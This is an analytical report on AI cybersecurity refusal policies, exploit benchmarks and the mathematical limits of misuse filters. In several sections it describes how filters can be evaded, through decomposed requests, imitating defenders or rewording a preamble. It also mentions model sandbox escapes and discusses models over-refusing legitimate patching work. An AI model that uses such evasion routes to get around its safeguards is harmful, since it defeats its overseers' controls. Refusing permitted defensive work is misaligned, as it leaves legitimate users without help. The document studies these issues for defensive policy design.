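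The finalists with the most accurate patches took further precautions, such as testing against several proofs or running the patched program on many new inputs. Human developers also write incomplete patches, and building and running *CyberGym* uncovered 18 old ones. Defenders therefore have good reason to ask for several ways to trigger a flaw, even after they have written a patch.

### From a crash to a complete attack

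Turning an input that triggers a flaw into an exploit was much harder for agents than producing the input. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks (17%) within two hours, and GPT-5.5 did so in 120. The researchers had switched off standard protections that modern systems use to hinder exploits. When they reran the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21.

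The true ceiling is below 898, because an unknown number of the flaws may not be exploitable. Between them, the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments solved 239 tasks. The headline numbers understate how often agents broke in. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one provided, which would make no difference to a real attacker.

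OpenAI has since reported higher ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The score for the ordinary model is about twice what Wang and colleagues found, so OpenAI probably ran the test differently.

Anthropic's newer results show the same gap between finding and exploiting flaws within a single test. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials on about 830 starting points, but took full control of only 17 targets. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

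The gap nearly disappears when a model can choose among many flaws. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 received crashes in 50 categories and could pick the most promising one to exploit. It built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. This version of the test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which confines an intruder to a small part of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's machine.

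ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript component, leaves several protections on but gives the model the patch for each flaw. It awards partial credit for 16 steps between reaching the flawed code and running code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos 5.1 reached the final step in 222 of 410 runs. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

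GPT-6 Astra has also built complete chains of exploits without a known flaw to start from. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser with extra protections and combined them to run commands on the computer underneath. It did something similar with an operating system, going from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

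Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. But most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level.

A proof of concept is still far more useful to an attacker who can use one of these models than to an attacker whose best tool exploits 2% of such flaws.

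### What the agents were told

These evaluations measure skills, and two users who need the same skills may still write different requests. Agents in ExploitGym and in the easier setting of CyberGym-E2E start with much the same material, namely the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. The instruction in ExploitGym is to build an exploit, and in CyberGym-E2E it is to write a patch. Real users do not have to state their goal, and may lie about it.

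Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the providers' filters off, under arrangements for approved researchers. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. The filters clearly detected a task that openly asked for an exploit. The experiment did not test whether they would allow a defender's request for help reproducing the same flaw, or block the same request from an attacker.

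The choice of flaws also limits how far the results apply. CyberGym-E2E contains only memory errors in C and C++ programs, because a computer can detect the resulting crash automatically. That excludes flaws like the online shop's missing invoice check, where the server sends the wrong invoice without crashing. Turning a proof into an attack may take very little extra work for such flaws, and the low exploitation rates in the table don't cover them.

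The scores also do not predict how often real attacks will succeed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that the benchmarks share no common scale and do not estimate the probability of real incidents. Most benchmarks give the agent a target, often with its source code, and end when the agent retrieves a secret or takes control. The agent does not have to choose a victim, deliver the exploit or avoid the victim's security staff.

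The agent is also authorised to attack every target, because each one is a copy that the researchers set up for that purpose, so these tests cannot measure whether a model detects when authorisation is missing.

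## Theory: what one request can reveal about who sent it

The overlap in technical work would matter less if attackers and defenders wrote noticeably different requests. Probability theory can show how different those requests would have to be. The provider's decision can be treated as a classification problem, in which the provider estimates how likely it is that an attacker sent a given security request. An attacker here is anyone who would use the answer to harm a system without authorisation, and a defender is anyone else who sends a security request.

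### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Before reading a request, the provider can only go by how much of its traffic comes from attackers. If they send 1% of security requests, the odds that any given request came from an attacker are 1 to 99. These are the prior odds. Reading the request changes them according to Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of attackers' requests that take this form, divided by the share of defenders' requests that do. If the ratio is 1, the request is equally common in both groups and the odds don't change. If it is 10, the odds rise to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%.

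A request can be rare among defenders and still have a low likelihood ratio. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) treat rarity among legitimate users as only weak evidence of bad intent, because administrators do some legitimate jobs very rarely. They suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use, which is essentially the likelihood ratio, may be more informative. They also say that a provider generally cannot deduce a user's true intent from the request alone.

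### A worked example

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, 1,000 from attackers and 99,000 from defenders. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Request | Share of attackers' requests | Share of defenders' requests | Number from attackers | Number from defenders | Chance that the sender is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a patch | 2% | 2% | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
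| Write an exploit for a known flaw | 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 495 | about 17% |
| Write ransomware | 5% | 0.001% | 50 | about 1 | about 98% |

Refusing requests to test patches would stop 20 requests from attackers and 1,980 from defenders. Such a request tells the provider nothing about who sent it, because attackers and defenders are equally likely to send one. A request for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. That outweighs the low prior odds that the sender is an attacker, so the provider can refuse and almost never be wrong. The exploit request is harder to judge because defenders send five out of every six, even though it is 20 times as common among attackers.

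A single request can therefore be enough to tell defenders from attackers when almost nobody in one of the groups would send it, but not when it is for dual-use work that both groups do.

These probabilities depend heavily on the prior. If attackers sent 10% of the traffic instead of 1%, the chance that an exploit request came from one would be about 69%. An account's history and a user's verified identity are useful partly because they change the odds before the request arrives.

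Designers of intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers for signs of a break-in, had the same problem in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site that logs a million events a day, about 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even if the system caught all 20 and raised a false alarm for only one in 100,000 harmless events, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected the staff to start ignoring them.

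The AI provider has an easier task, since 1% is a much higher base rate than 20 in a million. But even a filter that caught 99% of attackers' requests and wrongly flagged only 1% of defenders' would flag 990 from each group in every 100,000 requests, so half of its refusals would be mistakes.

### The lowest error any rule can reach

The base rate affects how many refusals are mistakes. The error rates themselves also have a limit, which does not depend on the base rate.

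Let *R* be the set of requests that a rule refuses. Write A(*R*) for the share of attackers' requests that fall in *R*, and D(*R*) for the share of defenders' requests that do. The false-refusal rate is then D(*R*), and the missed-misuse rate is 1 − A(*R*). Their sum is 1 − (A(*R*) − D(*R*)), so a rule does well if it refuses a much larger share of attackers' requests than of defenders'. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest such gap that any choice of *R* can produce. It follows that:

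false-refusal rate + missed-misuse rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

In their lecture notes, *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, Bates and Tecchio (2024) prove that the best rule reaches this limit exactly. That rule refuses every request more common among attackers than among defenders.

If the distance is 0, the two groups send the same requests in the same proportions, and no rule can do better than refusing at random. If it is 1, they never send the same request. Anywhere in between, some error is unavoidable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains that a test can avoid both kinds of error only when the two distributions have essentially no overlap. In Bates and Tecchio's more concrete description, a distance of 0.2 means that someone could match attackers' requests with defenders' requests so that 80% of the pairs were identical.

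Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score, and defenders' and attackers' scores form bell curves of equal width. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the total variation distance between the curves is about 0.38. With the best cut-off, halfway between the centres, the classifier refuses about 31% of defenders' requests and misses about 31% of attackers'. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, each error rate falls to about 7%. Even with a classifier this good, about seven in eight refusals would go to defenders if 1% of requests came from attackers.

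The bound also shows why the share of refusals that are correct is a poor measure of success. In the worked example, a rule that refuses only ransomware is right in 98% of its refusals but misses 95% of attackers' requests. Refusing exploit requests as well lowers the missed-misuse rate to 85% and raises the false-refusal rate to about 0.5%, so the sum of the two error rates falls from about 0.95 to 0.855. Refusing patch tests too leaves the sum at 0.855, because the missed-misuse rate falls by two percentage points and the false-refusal rate rises by two.

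A provider reads the whole request, so a rule that used a detail such as pasted source code could reach a lower error than these broad categories allow. But attackers can copy such details, so the distance between the groups depends partly on what attackers choose to do and may change after a provider measures it.

### What a sequence of requests adds

After one suspicious request, the sender may still be more likely to be a defender than an attacker, so a provider could wait for further evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for intrusion alarms, because responding to every alarm is costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring every alarm makes the detection system useless.

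Suppose that 1% of users are attackers, and that a provider observes five signals in a user's work, each three times as common among attackers as among defenders. Any one of these signals alone would raise the probability that the user is an attacker from 1% to about 3%. If the signals are independent within each group, their ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the five together raise the probability to about 71%.

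If the five signals all carry the same information, the ratio is still 3 and the probability is only about 3%. Five questions about the same crash may be closer to this case, because anyone who asks the first has a reason to ask the others.

Penetration testers cause a subtler problem because they do many suspicious things for one innocent reason. Suppose 30% of attackers and 10% of defenders show each of the five signals, and 1% of defenders are penetration testers who always show all five. Then at least 1% of defenders show all five, and at most 30% of attackers do, since only 30% show any given one. The combined ratio is therefore at most 30, and the probability that a user who shows all five is an attacker is at most about 23%. A provider that multiplied the ratios as if the signals were independent would calculate 71% and refuse many testers.

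A provider needs fewer observations to identify an attacker when each one is stronger evidence. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which studies the use of many accounts to copy an AI model, applies Abraham Wald's 1945 approximation. The average number of independent observations needed to identify an attacker is roughly a constant, set by the error rates the provider will accept, divided by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio among attackers. For error rates of 1% each, the constant is about 4.5. If an attacker's typical observation multiplies the odds that the sender is an attacker by 3, the provider needs about four observations. If it multiplies them by 1.05, the provider needs about 92, and the attacker may have finished by then.

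### When attackers imitate defenders throughout

If attackers send the same requests as defenders, in the same proportions and the same order, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability will still be 1% after the provider has read a thousand requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reaches the same result for accounts that pose as ordinary users. Their queries carry no information, so only the accounts visibly working on the forbidden task can reveal the campaign.

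However, an attacker who sends only what defenders send gets only the help that defenders get. For the file reader, that help would cover the work that repair and attack share, and the attacker would have to do the later stages alone or with another model.

Penetration testers make it easier for attackers to get help by posing as defenders. If a provider answers testers' requests for exploits and evasion, an attacker who imitates a tester can get the same help.

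### Mathematical limits on filters

The error bound applies to a provider that already knows how common every request is in each group. A real filter also has to work out what a request or answer means, and researchers have proved several limits on how well it can do this.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies semantic censorship, which means filtering text by its meaning instead of by a list of forbidden words. It begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malware. A filter that judges programs by what they do will therefore be wrong about some of them.

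This theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, although predicting what a program will do is hard in practice too. The theorem gives no error rate, so a filter might still correctly judge nearly all the programs that people actually request. Even knowing exactly what a program does, such as fetching another customer's invoice, would not show who wants it.

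Their other theorem covers filters that read only the model's answer. It assumes that the model will answer in any form the user requests, and that the user may be able to read forms that the filter cannot. Under these assumptions, a filter that must catch all harmful content has to block every answer or none. The theorem does not cover filters that also read the request, as many providers' filters do, or monitors of a model's internal activity like the ones OpenAI uses. Glukhov and colleagues recognise both gaps, but doubt that anyone could guarantee that internal monitoring is reliable.

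They also argue that a user can sometimes assemble forbidden content from answers that are each permitted, a form of decomposition. This works only if the user knows how to combine the answers and the answers supply something the user lacked. Since no filter on single answers can rule this out, they recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

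*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker can learn from harmless-looking answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from *p* to *q*, the paper defines the leakage as *q* × log(*q*/*p*). A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both are ninefold increases, but in the second case the attacker still has almost no idea what the answer is.

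The 2024 paper proves that if no single answer leaks more than ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. Ignoring that term, a provider that wants to fix the total an attacker can learn from 100 questions must limit each answer to a hundredth of that total. One way to enforce the per-answer limit is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak ten times the limit, the system answers only a tenth of the time, and legitimate users get a tenth of the value.

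A more general theorem in the paper shows that, however the limit is enforced, legitimate users can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what attackers want to know, or if the answers make attackers more confident of something harmless. Proofs of concept pose much the same problem, because the defender and the attacker both want to know which input triggers the flaw. A limit on what the attacker can learn therefore also limits the defender.

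This result does not apply directly to cyber requests. To apply it, the provider would have to specify the forbidden questions and know roughly what attackers already believe. Glukhov and colleagues tested their approach on multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, where success means learning one fact. A person or an agent has to build an exploit, so an attacker who has learned every relevant fact may still have days of work left. The theorem also assumes the same limit for everyone, so it does not rule out telling verified users more.

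*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The paper also proves that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model does.

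The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic, and it holds for Anthropic's classifiers. A provider with a filter as capable as the model would have little reason to keep the two separate. The model in the proof is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues designed it to behave badly in a particular way, and they concede that it may be contrived. They prove that no method of building filters outside a model works for every possible model. Their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe goes further than this, because a filter may still work well on the models that companies sell.

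Their result also concerns a different difficulty from the one in the worked example. Their harmful and innocent prompts differ, so a filter with enough time could tell them apart. But a defender and an attacker who want to test a patch may send exactly the same text, and no amount of extra computing power would help a filter distinguish those requests.

### Weighing consequences instead of identifying senders

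A provider could argue that it only needs to know whether answering a given kind of request does more good than harm, not who sent it. Linder and colleagues take this approach. Their framework scores the technical content of a request on five properties and ignores the user's stated purpose.

Let *b* be the benefit of answering a defender and *h* the harm of answering an attacker. The provider should answer when the odds that the sender is an attacker, multiplied by *h*, are less than *b*. With the invented numbers above, it should test patches for everyone unless *h* is more than 99 times *b*. For exploits, the threshold is about 5 times *b*. It should refuse to write ransomware, which defenders rarely request, unless *b* is more than about 50 times *h*.

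Both *b* and *h* have to measure the difference the answer makes, so both are small if the same program is easy to get elsewhere.

The same calculation can include partial answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) recommends full help when the user's intent is benign, limited help when it is ambiguous, and refusal when an answer would directly support harm. Suppose a complete exploit produces 1 unit of benefit for each defender who asks and 10 units of harm for each attacker. Answering all 595 exploit requests, 495 from defenders and 100 from attackers, would then produce 495 units of benefit and 1,000 of harm, so refusing is better. Now suppose a partial answer that explains the flaw produces 0.6 units of benefit per defender and only 2 units of harm per attacker. The totals are then 297 units of benefit and 200 of harm, so the partial answer is better than either refusing or answering in full, even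 though the provider still can't tell who is asking.

So the reply is correct that a sensible policy does not require identifying each sender. The policy still depends on the odds, unless the harm or benefit is so extreme that no plausible odds would change the decision. Setting the policy also requires an estimate of average harm, which is difficult because, as Linder and colleagues point out, a small fraction of attacks cause a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose that 19 of the 20 attackers who ask for a patch test would each do 10 units of harm, and the other would do 10,000. If helping the 1,980 defenders is worth 1,980 units, the provider would answer if its estimate left out that one attacker and refuse if it included them.

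Even with good estimates, a provider that can't tell the groups apart can lose much of the possible net benefit. If each of the 20 attackers would do 50 units of harm, answering everyone produces 1,980 units of benefit and 1,000 of harm. The provider should answer, for a net gain of 980. If it could identify the attackers and refuse only them, it would gain the full 1,980. Perfect information about the senders would therefore add 1,000 units, more than the provider can gain without it.

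## Written policies: judging topic, stated purpose or technical content

Providers make most of these judgements in advance, in written policies. According to Linder and colleagues, a company usually writes a detailed policy, produces examples from it, and trains its models and classifiers on those examples. If the policy has a gap, the trained system will therefore probably have it too.

The programmer repairing the file reader is a convenient test case for such policies. The programmer might ask a model to look for flaws in the source code, make a file that triggers one, write a patch, and run the patched program on that file and variations of it.

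### Topic and wording

The simplest policy refuses whole subjects, such as hacking or exploits. It blocks all four of the programmer's requests if their subject is "software vulnerabilities" and allows all four if it is "fixing code". A programmer may write only that the reader crashes on long titles, without mentioning security.

Alarming words are also a poor indicator of harm. Linder and colleagues report that three leading models refused to help collect users' posts from websites that try to keep automated programs out, but complied when asked to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably held passwords, download those files and erase a day of activity logs. The refused request mentioned decrypting and bypassing things, while the other used the vocabulary of routine administration, which may explain the result. Anthropic excludes web scraping from the scope of its cybersecurity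 classifiers.

A more careful topic rule could use an established catalogue of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, but the same technique can be routine on one system and suspicious on another. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a program start automatically when someone logs in to Windows with a request to make one start when a Cisco network device boots. ATT&CK and two other standard descriptions of attacks classify these requests identically. However, plenty of ordinary software starts automatically on Windows, and antivirus programs would probably notice a malicious case. Fewer people have a legitimate reason to do this on the network device, where detection is weaker and the work requires expertise.

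Topic is more useful for deciding which requests to examine more closely. The fast classifier in OpenAI's two-tier system only has to detect whether a message concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such messages. A slower model then makes the harder decision, so defining the topic too broadly uses some extra computing time but need not block anyone.

### Stated purpose

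Linder and colleagues also tested the cloud-storage request with two different preambles. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other, although both asked for exactly the same actions. The refused version was presumably the one with the explicitly malicious preamble that the researchers mention.

The test shows that a decision can depend on a sentence the user can easily change. One pair of requests and three unnamed models are too few to establish how often this happens.

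Refusing the openly malicious version was reasonable. Defenders hardly ever announce a plan to steal passwords, so the announcement is strong evidence of malicious intent, as is a request for ransomware. Not stating a purpose is weak evidence because most people don't state one, and claiming to be a defender is weak evidence because an attacker can claim it too. A policy can therefore count a stated malicious purpose heavily against a user, but should give a stated defensive purpose little weight in the user's favour. The models' help with the other version is more worrying, since collecting passwords and wiping logs is unusual in routine defence.

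Many requests state no purpose. OpenAI's example is a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could lead to a patch or an attack. The provider cannot tell from the request whether the code belongs to the user.

Purpose still matters in the rules that users agree to. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation covers. The company can investigate an account and close it for breaking this rule. The rule gives much less guidance to a model that must respond immediately and cannot investigate.

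A policy based on stated purpose would allow the whole loop both for a programmer who explained the repair and for an attacker who gave the same explanation.

### Rating the technical content

The framework that Linder and colleagues published in February 2026 rates what the model would actually do if it complied.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Four, from almost none to nearly all |
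| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user is an attacker | Five, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer demonstrates | Four, from a non-expert's to that of someone with ten or more years in security |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation | Four, from negligible to essential |
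| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often honest users would send such a request | Five, from almost never to routinely |

The researchers illustrate the levels of contribution by extending a single request. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution, and writing exploits for those vulnerabilities makes a meaningful one. If the model also finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack. The rating depends on how much work remains, not on the number of steps. If an answer could serve several attacks, raters should use the highest contribution it could reasonably make to any of them.

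The framework can therefore rate the online shop's proof of concept, which is nearly a complete attack, above the file reader's crash, whereas a topic rule would treat them alike.

Offensive risk covers how far the harm could spread, how hard it would be to undo and how likely anyone is to notice it. One of the researchers' examples mixes routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power with an instruction that would delay the switch to emergency power. They put it in the top level because people could die.

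An answer that draws on rare expertise helps an attacker who lacks it, but it also helps a small organisation that cannot afford a specialist. A high rating for technical complexity therefore makes the choice between answering and refusing more important, but doesn't indicate which is better.

The framework's dimensions came from a search for counterexamples. Cybersecurity experts first wrote requests that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious. They rated these on candidate dimensions, ignoring any stated intent, then looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently. Each such pair was a reason to add a dimension or move the boundary between two levels. They dropped dimensions that failed to separate cases, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. This is a good way to find missing considerations, although different experts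 might have found others. The researchers present the result as organised expert judgement, not as an objective measurement.

A provider needs a rule to turn the ratings into a decision. Linder and colleagues use decision trees, which check one rating at a time until they reach "comply" or "refuse". Their strictest example uses only two dimensions and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. They say this policy would certainly block too much legitimate work. Two looser examples use all five dimensions. The researchers recommend none of the three, because the right balance depends on how much risk the provider will accept.

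### How the ratings treat a repair

The programmer's search for flaws closely resembles one of the published examples, so its contribution to an attack is minimal. Writing the patch contributes even less, unless the patch reveals the flaw to an attacker. The strictest policy should allow the patch if its risk is low and its benefit moderate, but the paper's appendix shows it refusing a request with the same ratings.

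The triggering file is a harder case. If raters decide it makes a meaningful contribution and carries medium risk, the strictest policy refuses it, while the outcome under the looser policies depends partly on the benefit. Two requests in the appendix both make a meaningful contribution, carry medium risk, require an expert and are quite common among legitimate users. One of the example policies accepts the request with significant benefit and refuses the one with moderate benefit.

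This is a problem for people who repair software, because the framework defines a moderate benefit as one that addresses a narrow, specific vulnerability, as most repairs do. The definition also covers only benefits to the user and the user's organisation, so a volunteer who fixes a library that millions of people rely on would get no credit for protecting them. A provider could correct this by counting everyone the repair protects, but it would then have to estimate how many people use the software.

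Applying the framework at scale would also require a classifier to do the rating. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a short summary of the paper, reduces every dimension to low, moderate or high, which would be easier to automate but would lose distinctions the example policies rely on. Linder and colleagues' expert raters sometimes disagreed, for example about whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. Frequency was especially subjective because each expert judged it from experience at the places they had worked. The researchers suggest using real traffic data instead.

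They leave for later work the potentially important distinction between explaining how to do something and doing it for the user. The two can receive identical ratings, although a provider might want to allow the explanation and refuse the action.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published its own rules in July 2026, when it brought Fable 5 back after the export-control dispute. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories by how dangerous the activity is.

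The prohibited category includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and writing or even debugging malware. Anthropic prohibits these activities because it considers them far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual use, which includes exploit development, penetration testing and bug bounties, under which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic says context determines whether such work is legitimate or harmful, so a rule based on the request alone has little basis for allowing any of it.

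Low-risk dual use is work that tends towards defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Benign use includes debugging, deploying patches, analysing logs, and fixing vulnerabilities that are simple or already identified.

Anthropic treats vulnerability finding as low-risk or high-risk depending on whether other widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities. If they could, it reasons, Fable's help adds little for an attacker but gives a defender the chance to fix the flaws. Anthropic aims to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which includes finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

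The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance what a search will find. When the programmer asks for flaws in the file reader, the code may contain one missing length check or a flaw that would take a specialist weeks to find. The request is the same in both cases, but its category under the rule depends on which flaw the model finds. The provider therefore has to check the model's output or its work in progress, or guess from the type of software. The rule also withholds help with the flaws that the programmer is least able to find alone.

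The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the breach as serious. It would give the same breach the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a search that Anthropic blocks on Fable this year could become acceptable next year without any change in the model.

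The safety margin can make the outcome uncertain even when a request's category is clear. Low-risk dual use overlaps considerably with this margin. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but says it still blocks a large fraction of them. Some benign requests also fall within the margin, and Anthropic counts those blocks as likely false positives. Because a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed, the programmer cannot tell from the published categories whether an ordinary code search will be blocked.

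According to Anthropic's current help page, updated in October 2026, all users of its generally available models can review code, patch known issues and find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. This differs from July, when Anthropic classed malware reverse engineering, a central part of malware analysis, as benign. The interruptions may be false positives from the safety margin, or newer models may have different rules. Anthropic does not explain the difference, so the July list is not a reliable guide for malware analysts.

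### OpenAI's rules for dual-use requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released in February, divides sensitive requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational work that someone could misuse. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and vulnerability research by agents, as long as the work does no active harm. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or running malware on other people's systems.

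These definitions combine several kinds of evidence. A provider can judge an exploit's complexity from the technical content of the answer. Whether a use is educational depends partly on its purpose, and the request may misstate whether a system belongs to someone else.

OpenAI's account of the intended response is also unclear. It says the model should comply fully with low-risk requests and, for high-risk ones, give as much help as it can without the risky details. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI says it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and it does not separate them by risk. It also gave logged-in users access to the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. The programmer could not tell from this how much help to expect with the triggering file.

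The boundaries were difficult to apply, even with a written taxonomy. OpenAI tested its slower monitoring model on hard cases that cybersecurity experts had labelled, including some on the border between low and high risk. The monitor caught 88.8% of the high-risk or harmful answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were in those groups. OpenAI had deliberately favoured catching dangerous answers over avoiding false alarms, and ordinary traffic should contain a smaller share of borderline cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that experts may disagree about edge cases even after training.

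The rules for GPT-6 Astra are stricter. According to Campus Technology, the generally available version reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. That term could cover only working attacks, or also a file that only crashes the program that opens it.

OpenAI's current help page is also unclear about whether accounts without special access can get help with patch validation, the last step of the loop. It lists threat modelling, secure code review and patching as the main uses for these accounts. It lists patch validation under Daybreak Blue, a tier that requires approval. But the two lists overlap, since code review appears in both, so OpenAI may also help ordinary users validate patches.

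OpenAI concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Astra mistakes a request to find and patch a vulnerability for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when the safeguards flag an action, users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may have to review it, whereas a task running through the API stops. If the safeguards block an agent while it is testing a patch, the programmer may have to restart the job.

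### Judging the target

An agent can often inspect a system before acting on it, so a policy can rely on what the agent finds, which is better evidence than the user's description. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose such a policy for attacks on websites. Several of them work at the security company Gray Swan, which published the framework in June 2026.

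They argue that agents put too much trust in the address the user supplies. A familiar public address may lead to a private test copy, and an address that looks private may not lead to one. The agent should examine the target to work out what kind of system it is, for example by reading its pages and checking its security certificate. It should then decide based on both this evidence and the user's stated intent.

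The framework sorts targets into three groups. Agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, because a mistake there could cause catastrophic harm. They should always help with obvious practice targets, such as security competitions and dummy sites on the user's own machine. For everything else, which includes most cybersecurity work, the decision depends on context. Jones and colleagues leave the rules for this third group to future consultation with policymakers, security professionals and AI companies.

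Inspection can show what a system is, but not whether its owner has agreed to a test. Jones and colleagues accept that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation. They also warn against treating documents as proof, because a user could easily forge them.

The framework works well for someone repairing the online shop. It allows sending the proof of concept to a dummy copy on a private machine, and calls for more scrutiny when the target is the live site. It is less useful for the file reader, because the programmer and the attacker can both make their crashing file on a private machine. The attacker can later use the file on a real target that the agent never sees.

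The ban on critical systems also hinders defenders. A hospital's security team would get no help testing the hospital's live website, even with full authorisation. The team could test a copy, but would miss any weakness that exists only in the live system. Anthropic made a similar choice by classing assessments of industrial control systems as high-risk.

### The loop under each policy

The table below applies each policy to the programmer's work on the file reader, assuming an ordinary account with no special access.

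| Policy | Find the flaw | Make a triggering file | Write the patch | Test the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or wording | Depends on vocabulary | Depends on vocabulary | Depends on vocabulary | Depends on vocabulary |
| Stated purpose | Allowed if the user gives a good reason | Allowed if the user gives a good reason | Allowed if the user gives a good reason | Allowed if the user gives a good reason |
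| Linder and colleagues | Probably allowed by the looser policies | Depends on the ratings and the chosen policy | Probably allowed | Depends on the ratings and the chosen policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Allowed if other models could find it, subject to the safety margin | Unclear; exploit development blocked | Allowed if the flaw is simple or known | Unclear |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Allowed for the user's own source code | Unclear; exploit validation may be interrupted | Allowed for known issues | Unclear |
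| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Allowed as code review | Unclear; proof-of-concept exploits refused | Allowed | Unclear; listed under an approved tier |
| Jones and colleagues | Not covered for source code | Probably allowed on a private test system | Not covered | Probably allowed on a private test system |

Anthropic and OpenAI are clearest about allowing help with patches and vaguest about allowing help producing evidence that a patch is needed and that it works. This is partly because "exploit validation" and "proof-of-concept exploit" can each describe anything from a crash to a break-in. The companies could be clearer by saying whether they allow an input that only triggers a flaw, and whether the answer changes when the user supplies the source code or asks for a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned.

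Clearer wording would not solve the problem of decomposition, in which an attacker splits an attack into separate requests. A rater may score every request correctly and still miss the attack, which is why Linder and colleagues call their framework "necessary but not sufficient". They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real example of decomposition. Even if a provider knew that all the requests came from the same person, it would have to assess their combined effect instead of only rating each one separately.

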